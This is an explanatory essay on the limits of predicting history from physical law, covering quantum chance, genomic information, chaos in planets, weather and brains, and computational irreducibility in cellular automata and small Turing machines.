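$$\Delta b_n = \Delta b\left(1 + \frac{2l}{r}\right)^n$$

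Once $\Delta b_n$ is as large as $r$, it is uncertain which ball will be hit next. For real billiard balls this takes about 8 collisions, and for bumper cars about 25. For the molecules in air or water it takes less than one, because the quantum uncertainty is comparable to the size of the molecules from the start.

Albrecht and Phillips then trace a coin toss back to water molecules. The random motion of molecules in our nerves makes the timing of a signal uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. They calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to switch heads and tails. They call this a plausibility argument. It is fairly weak, because their coin is a centimetre wide and, by their formula, turns more than 600 times a second, whereas a real coin turns only tens of times a second.

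The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a counterexample to Albrecht and Phillips's broader claim. People can bet on the millionth digit of $\pi$, which no quantum event can change. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only if someone chose which digit to bet on without regard to its value, and that the chance comes from this choice, whether a person's neurons or a roulette wheel made it. They admit they cannot check every case.

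The calculation about water matters most for evolution, and it is much more convincing than the one about the coin toss. It makes it likely that quantum chance affects ordinary mutations too. But not every quantum fluctuation changes an organism, because cells correct most copying errors and many different molecular motions lead to the same copy.

### How much information is missing?

We can use bits to measure the information that the laws leave out. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, and learning of an event that was certain provides none.

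The human genome has about 3.1 billion sites, each occupied by one of four chemical letters. A point mutation replaces the letter at one site with one of the three others. If all these changes are equally likely, picking out one of them takes

$$\log_2(3 \times 3.1\times10^9) \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

In reality some sites mutate more often than others, which lowers the average slightly.

A child typically has about 70 point mutations that neither parent had. Listing them at 33 bits each takes about 2,300 bits, but we need only about 2,000 because their order doesn't matter. Each parent also passes on one of two versions of each of 23 chromosomes, which adds 46 bits, and more if we count the pieces that the paired chromosomes exchange.

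The same method works for a whole lineage. The first comparison of the human and chimpanzee genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences. If half of them arose on the human side, specifying those 17.5 million changes takes about 180 million bits, or 23 megabytes. The total cannot grow forever, because new mutations eventually overwrite old ones. Listing a whole human genome at two bits per letter takes 6.2 billion bits, slightly more than one compact disc holds.

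Most of this information makes little difference to the organism. By common estimates, natural selection preserves the exact sequence of only about a tenth of our DNA. A change elsewhere usually has no noticeable effect, but a single changed letter in a haemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents. Often, many different changes would have the same effect. If any of 1,000 mutations would disable a certain gene, it takes only about 23 bits to specify that one of them happened, instead of 33 to specify which. An outcome that selection makes nearly certain takes almost no information to specify.

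Nobody knows how many bits would remain if we counted only the features that make us human. The genome is also just one part of the history, so a derivation of Laplace's lecture would also need the accidents that shaped the climate, the French Revolution and his own life.

### A program that computes every history

Producing every possible history at once takes little information. A program that prints one particular random string of a million bits generally has to be about a million bits long, but a program that prints all possible strings of that length can be very short.

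*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) applies this to whole universes. A short program can run every possible program, alternating between them so that none has to finish before another starts. If a computer could in principle calculate our universe, this short program will eventually produce each moment of our history. Schmidhuber concludes that all universes together require less information than almost any one of them.

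Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that the universe as a whole may have a short description. He assumes that the early universe had a simple wavefunction and that wavefunctions never collapse to a single result. The uncertainty principle requires small quantum fluctuations in the early universe, and gravity magnifies them. The wavefunction eventually includes a branch where the Earth formed in one place and another where it formed a metre further north. Interactions with the surroundings prevent people in one branch from seeing the other branches, so they see a complicated world even though a short formula describes all the branches together.

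Even if Schmidhuber or Tegmark is right, a reasoner who wants to learn about us from the laws still has to find us among all the histories. Tegmark's example shows how much information this takes. A scientist measures $n$ atoms, each equally likely to give "up" or "down". The final wavefunction includes all $2^n$ possible records and is easy to describe, but specifying the record one particular scientist sees takes $n$ bits, as many as the record contains.

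Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the same point with the binary numbers written in a row (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string appears somewhere in the row, including a complete digital film of our universe. But specifying where the film is takes a number as long as the film. Hutter says that a theory that gives the row without this location is closer to "a theory of nothing".

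Locating one person takes little information only if most of the history is already settled. Hutter calculates that in a universe with our stars and planets, picking out the sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, picking out the Earth from the sun's planets takes 3, and picking out one living person takes 33. The total is 111 bits, less than the information in four point mutations. But if the theory leaves quantum events to chance, specifying their outcomes takes a huge number of additional bits.

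One could instead search the output for something that matches an observation, such as a page of Laplace's essay. The observation would then serve as the address, so a reasoner who has never observed anything could not search this way.

Schmidhuber suspects that quantum events only look random and that a short program generates them. If so, a short program could produce our history alone, with no need for a long address to pick it out. Hartle sees no evidence for such a program, but it is hard to rule out because no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data.

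Running all the programs would also take far longer than running the right one. Schmidhuber's version gives the first program every second step, the next one half of the remaining steps, and so on, so program number $k$ gets one step in $2^k$. Running it for $T$ steps takes about $2^k T$ steps in total. If the programs are binary strings, even a ten-digit one comes after 1,023 shorter ones, which multiplies the work by more than $10^{300}$. A better schedule would reduce the factor to about $2^L$ for a program of $L$ bits. Hutter guesses that the shortest program for the known laws might be about 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, which would make the factor about $10^{4800}$.

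Computing only the branches of a single quantum universe has a similar problem, because 100 events with two outcomes each can already produce $10^{30}$ branches. A quantum computer could represent many branches at once, but reading out the result would give just one at random.

Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" with unlimited time, and Tegmark points out that his measure of information depends only on a program's size, not on how long it runs. Both are concerned with how short a description of everything that exists could be, and neither gives a practical way to calculate what happened here.

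### What if quantum mechanics is deterministic?

The textbook answer to the measurement problem is that the wavefunction collapses at random to one result. Tegmark accepts that his argument would fail if this were true, because each measurement of an atom in his example would add a new bit to the description of the universe.

Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic alternative in which particles always have exact positions. Nobody can know these positions precisely enough to predict results, so the results look random. Which history happens then depends on the initial conditions as well as the laws. The laws allow many starting arrangements of the particles, and some of these lead to histories in which the gamma ray misses the barley.

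In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2022) asks whether laws could allow exactly one history. Ordinary determinism allows many histories, one for each possible starting state. Despite its name, superdeterminism also allows many. In superdeterministic theories, the hidden properties of particles are correlated with the detector settings that experimenters choose.

Chen constructs a version of the many-worlds theory that allows only one history. It adds a simple law specifying the initial quantum state of the multiverse. Laplace's demon could then deduce everything that happens in every branch without observing anything. But people inside the multiverse would still not know which branch they were in, and Chen accepts that their predictions would remain probabilistic. He also doubts that many-worlds theorists have explained what probability means when every outcome happens.

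The many-worlds and Bohmian theories can predict the same experimental results, and collapse theories can come very close. Chen concludes that no experiment could show whether our laws allow only one history. A reasoner inside the universe would have to learn the outcomes of past quantum events from the traces they left, whichever theory is true.

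## How far ahead does chaos allow prediction?

A reasoner that has to measure the state of the world will always get it slightly wrong. Often the error hardly matters. A pendulum released a millimetre out of place still swings almost exactly as expected. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess. Laplace's demon avoids the problem because it knows the starting state exactly.

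### The forecast horizon

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart. After a time $t$, the distance between them is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

The number $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth over a long time, and a positive value means chaos. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches $\Delta$, the largest error we can tolerate. Setting $\delta(t) = \Delta$ and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

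$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

Better measurements extend the forecast little, because its length grows only with the logarithm of their accuracy. The error doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by $\ln 1000/\ln 2$, or about ten, doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

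Errors in the positions of the planets grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) roughly every 5 million years, according to *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020). At that rate, an error of one metre grows to the distance from the Earth to the sun in about 129 million years, and an error of one millimetre does so in about 163 million years.

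So nobody can calculate where the planets will be in 5 billion years. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau instead computed 2,501 possible futures, varying the size of Mercury's starting orbit by less than a metre. In 99% of them the planets carried on much as they do now. In the other 1%, Mercury's orbit became much more elongated. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports 16 collisions in these runs: nine between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the sun, and one between Mars and the sun.

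In one simulation, the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 close variants of it, and another planet hit the Earth in 48 of them, according to Laskar's *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). Richard Zeebe, in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015), found no such instability in 1,600 runs and asked whether the earlier result came from a numerical method that handled Mercury's close approaches too coarsely. That is possible, but if the chance of instability were 1 in 2,501 per run, a set of 1,600 runs would miss it about half the time.

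Astronomers have a better idea of the odds of a collision than of whether one will happen. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* also reports 10,560 runs with simpler equations, which average over the planets' individual orbits. Of these, 42 (0.4%) ended in a collision, compared with 0.6% of the 2009 runs. Given the small number of collisions, the two figures are compatible.

### Three black holes

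Boekholt and colleagues studied how much precision it takes to predict the motion of three bodies that attract one another. They simulated 1,212 sets of three equal masses, released from rest, until one body escaped, and then ran each simulation backwards. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, so an accurate calculation should return to its starting point.

With roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the simulations failed this test. More precision helped, but slowly. If $p$ is the error that the program tolerates at each step, the fraction that failed was about

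$$f \approx 1.4\,p^{0.029}$$

so making $p$ a thousand times smaller reduced the failures by less than a fifth.

Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about $10^{51}$ Planck lengths, the distance at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail. Putting $p = 10^{-51}$ into the formula gives $f \approx 0.05$, so an error smaller than the Planck length would change the outcome in up to 5% of such systems. Newton's mechanics surely does not hold at that scale, and the figure is only for systems with no overall rotation, but it does show how little we can gain from extra precision.

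*Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) finds that even three-body systems have regions of starting positions where a tiny change doesn't affect the outcome. These regions appear at every scale examined. The statistics also remain reliable in the chaotic regions. Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most precise simulations and could not tell the two overall distributions of lifetimes apart, even though individual systems broke up at very different times.

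### Lorenz's stronger claim

In principle, the horizon formula lets us forecast as far ahead as we like if we measure accurately enough, but in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this might not be true of the weather. Errors in the large-scale winds double in about five days, but errors in a thunderstorm double in a few minutes, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026). The small-scale errors then spread to larger scales. In Lorenz's model, individual clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

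Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes captures smaller movements of air, but errors in these grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

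$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original range.

The same thing follows from a formula for turbulence in Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*. The growth rate of an error $\delta$ in the speed of the air depends on its size and is roughly $\varepsilon/\delta^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones, per kilogram of air. The error therefore grows as $d\delta/dt \approx \varepsilon/\delta$, which gives

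$$T \approx \frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{2\varepsilon}$$

As the initial error $\delta_0$ shrinks to zero, $T$ approaches $\Delta^2/2\varepsilon$ and stops growing.

This formula breaks down below the scale of the smallest eddies, where the air's viscosity smooths the flow and errors grow exponentially again, as in ordinary chaos. In principle, more accurate measurements could then extend the forecast. Valadão and colleagues calculate that this would take unrealistic accuracy, and the random motion of molecules would interfere first. Palmer adds that nobody has proved Lorenz's claim for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Budanur and Kantz (2022) provide some evidence for it in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, where they found that smaller errors grow faster.

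Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested whether the motion of molecules alone could make turbulence unpredictable. No computer can yet simulate the full equations for air as turbulent as the atmosphere, so they used a simplified "shell model". It has one variable for each size of eddy, and each size is half the one before. With values typical of the air near the ground, eddies of size $\ell$ became unpredictable after a time

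$$t \approx 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

This is about two seconds for an eddy 10 centimetres across and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. Different kinds of molecular noise led to the same probabilities for the larger eddies' speeds, so their statistics were predictable even though individual eddies were not. We don't yet know whether real air behaves like the shell model.

### How far ahead can we forecast the weather?

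The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Estimates from newer physics-based models are 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

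Recent AI models learn to forecast from about 40 years of past weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures, with far less computation. One of them, Pangu-Weather, makes useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to 9.3 days ahead.

Pangu-Weather normally moves forward a day at a time, and tiny errors in it grow much more slowly than Lorenz's argument implies. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tried a version that moves forward an hour at a time. In that version, tiny errors grew much faster and the forecasts were useful for only 2 days. They think the daily version does better because its training data leave out the fastest changes, so it learns the average effect of those changes on the large-scale weather but not the errors they would cause.

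Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, another AI model, to test whether a better starting state could extend forecasts beyond two weeks. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather over the next 14 days, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather instead, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

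Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The adjustments also partly corrected faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by 21% at most. Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), kept the original starting states, adjusted GraphCast itself, and found similar improvements. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that a starting state is more accurate.

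Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather, so the true limit could be beyond 30 days. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also found that large-scale errors dominated forecasts of two winter storms. The two-week limit may well be too low, but adding a few weeks would make almost no difference to a derivation that has to cover billions of years.

### Why climate is easier to predict than weather

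We can be sure that July in Paris will be warmer than January, because the sun is higher in the sky, but nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Many chaotic systems settle into a limited set of states, called an attractor, and we can often calculate how much time they spend in each part of it without knowing which state they will be in at a given moment. Forecasters use a similar idea for shorter periods. Palmer explains that they typically run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states to estimate the probability of rain.

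Heninger and Johnson accept that we can predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems, but point out two exceptions. In some systems, the statistics change unpredictably. Others can settle into any of several long-run patterns, depending on how they start.

### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson introduced an investigation for the research group AI Impacts with an argument against unbounded machine intelligence. They apply the argument even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, as long as it has to obey the laws of physics. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares chess with pinball. A more intelligent player can plan better chess moves, but nobody can plan a pinball shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before coming back. A machine could still win by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

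Much of the evidence in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) comes from experiments on animals. Single neurons from sea slugs and lobsters can fire chaotically. In one experiment, researchers exposed the retinas of salamanders and humans to regular flashes of light. Below nine flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine, the responses alternated between two patterns, and above 12 they repeated only every four flashes. Above 15, they became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a scent.

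The evidence for chaos in whole brains is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or just noise, except during epileptic seizures, when the chaos is clear. Chaos in some neurons also doesn't mean that the random motion of molecules affects what a person does. That happens only if the randomness is amplified at every scale from molecules to the whole brain, rather than averaging out at some scale in between. AI Impacts thinks that some parts of the brain probably do amplify it all the way in some circumstances, but says the answer is "less clear than we had hoped".

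AI Impacts also claims that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. This is plausible for some cells. In a network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, or at least 100 times a second, and no measurement could be accurate enough to offset that growth. But during a seizure, errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a thousandfold better measurement would extend the prediction by 3 to 5 seconds.

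A copy whose neurons fire at different times from the original's could still do the same things. If you ask someone their name, you will almost certainly get the same answer whatever the exact timing of their neurons. AI Impacts agrees that some behavior is predictable, because parts of the brain may not be chaotic and some of the chaos may have stable statistics. Even a simulation that diverged from the original person might still behave in ways that person plausibly could have. AI Impacts is unsure whether it would, because the range of plausible behavior might also change chaotically.

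### Predicting a person or the course of evolution

If AI Impacts is right about brains, nobody could have scanned Laplace's brain in 1794 and calculated the exact wording of his lecture the following year, though anyone who knew him could have predicted that he would give it in French.

Evolution is harder to predict because it has gone on for so long. The weather affects which seeds germinate and which animals meet and mate, so within a few weeks a tiny error can change which individuals are born. A few of these changes become frozen accidents, chance events that shape later evolution. Even the planets' current positions would be impossible to calculate from their positions when life began. Over 4 billion years, an error in them would grow by a factor of about $10^{347}$, if it could keep growing at the same rate. The distance from the Earth to the sun is about $10^{46}$ Planck lengths,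 so even an initial error of one Planck length would outgrow it.

We can predict climate statistically because sunlight makes July warm every year, whatever the weather was like in June. Evolution is harder to predict this way because organisms change the conditions in which their descendants live. Bacteria that released oxygen, for example, transformed the atmosphere for all later life. A reasoner could predict a result of evolution only if natural selection or physical constraints led to it from many different histories.

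## What is computational irreducibility, and has it been proved of anything?

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states substantially faster than running it. Irreducibility would be an obstacle even for a reasoner that knows the starting state exactly, whereas chaos limits what a reasoner can predict from measurements. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s while studying very simple programs called cellular automata. Nobody has proved that any of his main examples is irreducible, although there are proofs of several weaker statements.

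### Running rule 30 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a rule for producing the next row. A cell's new colour depends on its present colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. This is rule 30:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
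|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answers 00011110, read as a binary number, make 30. Starting from one black cell in an endless white row, the rule gives:

```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of row 2 is white because the three cells above it are 111. The middle cell of row 3 is black because the three above it are 100.

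The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that this column does not settle into a repeating pattern in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. He has run many statistical tests on it and found no significant departure from randomness. One can find the middle cell of row $n$ by filling in all the rows above it, which takes about $n^2$ cell updates, or about a trillion for row 1,000,000.

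Rule 150 is almost the same as rule 30, but it has a shortcut. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the left, centre and right cells, rule 30 gives the remainder when $p + q + r + qr$ is divided by 2, and rule 150 leaves out the $qr$. Under rule 150, the $n$th cell in the column next to the centre, counting the starting row as the first, is black if $n$ written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. One million has 20 binary digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Nobody knows a formula like this for the centre column of rule 30.

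Other parts of the rule 30 pattern do have formulas. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) studies the diagonals parallel to the pattern's right-hand edge. The eighth diagonal repeats every 32 rows, so its cell in row 1,000,000 is white, the same as in row 0. Deeper diagonals take longer to repeat. The centre column reaches the 54th diagonal after little more than 50 rows, and that diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 rows, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

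### Wolfram's claim

In a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram treated physical processes as computations. He suggested that predicting many of them takes about as much computation as the processes themselves. On this view, systems that a simple formula can predict, such as one planet orbiting one star, are the exception.

Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives a general reason to expect computational irreducibility, which he calls the principle of computational equivalence. It holds that almost all processes whose behavior is not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. A brain or computer that tries to predict such a process therefore has no general advantage over it. The principle is a conjecture, and even if true, it would not be enough by itself to establish irreducibility. Two computers may be able to run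 exactly the same programs, yet one may finish a task much sooner because it uses a better method.

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with chaos, but a process can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. For example, the equation $x_n = 4x_{n-1}(1 - x_{n-1})$ produces a chaotic sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, in which a tiny error doubles at each step on average. It also has an exact solution:

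$$x_n = \sin^2\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

Someone who knows $x_0$ to a little over 300,000 decimal places can compute the millionth term directly. Rule 30 starts from exactly one black cell, so there is nothing to measure, but we know of no way to skip ahead. Laplace's demon would have neither problem, because it knows the initial state exactly and has unlimited computing power.

### What counts as a shortcut?

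Wolfram originally called a process computationally irreducible if one can reach its $n$th state only by going through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this is too strict. A program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped, using a rule adjusted to match, and swap the colours back at the end. It would get the right answer without producing any of rule 30's earlier rows, but it would save no work.

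The definition also has to be about a single program that works for every $n$, because for any one value of $n$, the fastest program just prints the answer.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow a program to follow the process approximately. Let $f(n)$ be the $n$th state, and let $T(n)$ be the time that the fastest step-by-step program takes to produce $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$ in order. A program follows the process approximately if it produces intermediate results $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ and a fixed helper program can turn each $r_i$ into $f(i)$ in much less than the average time per state, $T(n)/n$. The function $f$ is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it follows the process approximately.

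They use this to prove that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than the best step-by-step program, apart from a constant factor. The proof takes any program for $f$ and adds the helper after each intermediate result. This produces a step-by-step program, which needs at least about $T(n)$ steps. But the helper runs only $n$ times, and each run takes much less than $T(n)/n$ steps, so the original program must itself need at least about $T(n)$ steps.

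This first version did not give the helper enough time even to write down row $n$ of rule 30, which has $2n+1$ cells. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) gives the helper slightly more time. It also distinguishes functions that are irreducible for every $n$ from those that are irreducible only for infinitely many. Its theorems apply only to functions that have a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Some artificial functions have none, because every program for them can be replaced by a much faster one.

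All of this shows what would follow if a function were irreducible, but not that any particular function is. Zwirn and Delahaye leave proving that of a specific function as an open problem and list candidates, including $2^n$, $n!$, the $n$th prime number, rule 30 and rule 110.

The first three are poor candidates because they have known shortcuts. Repeated squaring, with doubling where needed, gives $2^{1000}$ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. One can find $n!$ by multiplying the numbers in groups, without calculating the earlier factorials. Mathematicians can count the primes below a large number without listing them. In a 2013 paper, Zwirn accepts that powers and factorials don't require all the earlier values, and proposes new candidates, again without proof.

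Zwirn (2023) says in *Explaining Emergence* that the irreducibility of rule 110 and of Langton's ant has yet to be proved. Langton's ant is an imaginary ant on a grid that turns right on black squares and left on white ones, changes the square's colour and steps forward. On a blank grid it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps and then repeats a 104-step pattern forever, so a simple formula gives its position from then on. The ant is therefore not irreducible from a blank grid, though it might be from other starting patterns.

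### What complexity theory has proved

In 1965, before Wolfram proposed computational irreducibility, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general limit on shortcuts, an early version of the time hierarchy theorem. Under this theorem, computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. For instance, some problems can be solved in about $n^2(\log n)^2$ steps but not in about $n^2$.

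The proof uses a program $D$ that takes the code of any program $Q$ as input. $D$ runs $Q$ on $Q$'s own code for a limited number of steps and, if $Q$ finishes, gives the opposite yes-or-no answer. Suppose a much faster program gave the same answers as $D$. When run on its own code, it would finish within the limit, so $D$ would give the opposite answer for that code. This contradicts the assumption that their answers match, so the faster program cannot exist.

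So no general method can greatly speed up every program, since it would have to speed up $D$. But $D$ was designed specifically to resist shortcuts, so the proof doesn't show whether rule 30, a molecule or evolution has a shortcut.

The evidence about rule 110 is stronger. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. In Cook's construction, the simulation could take exponentially longer than the original computation. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown. They concluded that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated, using very little memory, into the question of what colour a certain cell of rule 110 will be after a certain number of steps.

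A parallel computer with one processor per cell can update a whole row at once, so it reaches row $n$ after $n$ rounds instead of about $n^2$ separate updates. A much larger speed-up would reduce the time to a fixed power of $\log n$, using a number of processors that grows only polynomially. The problems that allow this form the class NC. Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most complexity theorists doubt that, but nobody has proved that P and NC differ. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a better method for an ordinary computer, such as one that takes $n^{1.5}$ steps instead of $n^2$.

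### Universal rules with predictable runs

A universal rule can still be easy to predict from some starting states. If every cell of rule 110 starts white, every cell stays white forever. Wolfram notes that universality means only that suitable starting states exist, and implies nothing about a particular state or how long a particular result takes to compute.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a less trivial example. It runs on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. The game is universal, and no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out. But one pattern, the glider gun, releases a small group of cells called a glider every 30 steps, and each glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can calculate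 where the gliders will be after a trillion steps.

In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published a method that finds many such shortcuts automatically. It is now called HashLife and works like this:

1. It divides the grid into square blocks. For an 8×8 block, it calculates what the central 4×4 square will look like two steps later. Cells outside the block are too far away to affect this.
2. It stores the answer. If the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid or at any later time, the program looks up the answer instead of recalculating it.
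3. It combines small blocks into larger ones and stores the answers for those too. Each time the width of the block doubles, the stored answer reaches twice as many steps ahead.

For repetitive patterns, HashLife can jump ahead by enormous numbers of steps. In a disorderly pattern few blocks recur, and storing them can make HashLife slower than ordinary simulation. The program and the universal rule are the same in both cases, so the speed-up depends on the starting pattern.

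### Are the rule 30 questions still open?

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column:

- Does it ever become periodic?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the $n$th cell take at least about $n$ steps?

All three were still listed as open by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler in October 2026.

There has been some progress on the first. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that no column ever settles on one colour if the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. The proof works backwards. For the centre to stay white forever, the starting row must have black cells at every odd distance to the left beyond some point, which is impossible if it has only finitely many.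 Condrey has not ruled out that the column eventually alternates between black and white.

The second question is easy to answer for the average over all possible starting rows, because black and white then occur equally often. But Wolfram says it is unclear what this implies for a starting row with only one black cell.

The third question is closest to irreducibility. Wolfram strongly suspects that there is no shortcut, and he failed to train a neural network to find one. But the obvious lower limit on the work is only about $\log n$ steps, the time it takes to read the digits of $n$, which is far below the $n^2$ updates of direct simulation. Even a proof that at least $n$ steps are needed would leave room for a large shortcut, and Wolfram expects that some method needs fewer than $n^2$.

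Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers had studied 3-SAT far more heavily than rule 30, yet in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found 3-SAT algorithms faster than the exponential time hypothesis allowed.

### Testing every small machine

In January 2026 Wolfram ran every program of a certain size and compared their speeds, instead of looking for a proof about all possible programs. The Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* describes this work.

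The programs were Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine started with a whole number written in binary and, if it halted, left another number as its answer. There are 2,985,984 such machines with three states and two symbols. About 1.45 million seem to halt for every input, and together they compute about 18,000 different functions. Wolfram found about 13,000 machines, which he calls "isolates", whose function no other three-state machine computes, apart from trivially equivalent copies. No machine of the same size can compute an isolate's function faster, even if the isolate is slow.

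Some isolates are very slow. The running time of number 1342057, for example, grows exponentially with the number of digits in the input. But the function it computes is simple, because the difference between output and input repeats in a cycle of 16. Wolfram searched the 4.3 billion machines with four states, one more than number 1342057 has, and found a machine that computes the same function in at most seven steps for large inputs.

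Another machine, number 600720, takes 315,391 steps to process the number 34. Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, but none is substantially faster. He expects that as machines get larger, there will be more and more functions that a bigger machine cannot speed up much. The study doesn't prove this, and a machine with five or fifty states might still compute the function of number 600720 quickly.

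Such small machines may also tell us little about hard problems. None with up to four states and two symbols can double every number or square every number, and a good method for the travelling salesman problem needs many more instructions than these machines have. A search limited to tiny programs leaves out most of the clever methods that people use to save time.

### Is irreducibility just complexity theory, or a matter of description?

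The proven parts of computational irreducibility largely restate complexity theory, since the time hierarchy theorem and P-completeness both belong to that field. Zwirn and Delahaye add the requirement that a program must pass near the earlier states, but they have no proven example of it. Neither Wolfram nor complexity theorists have proved his most distinctive claim, that irreducibility is common in nature and among simple programs picked without any particular purpose.

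Another objection is that irreducibility depends on how we describe a process. Zwirn's 2013 paper reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with a shortcut and rewrote its rules in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. But if translating between the two forms is quick, the new form only looks irreducible, because anyone can translate the game back, use the shortcut and translate the answer. Zwirn proves more generally that if each of two functions can be calculated quickly from the other, either both are irreducible or neither is. A description that leaves out details is different, and Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that it can make some apparently irreducible automata predictable.

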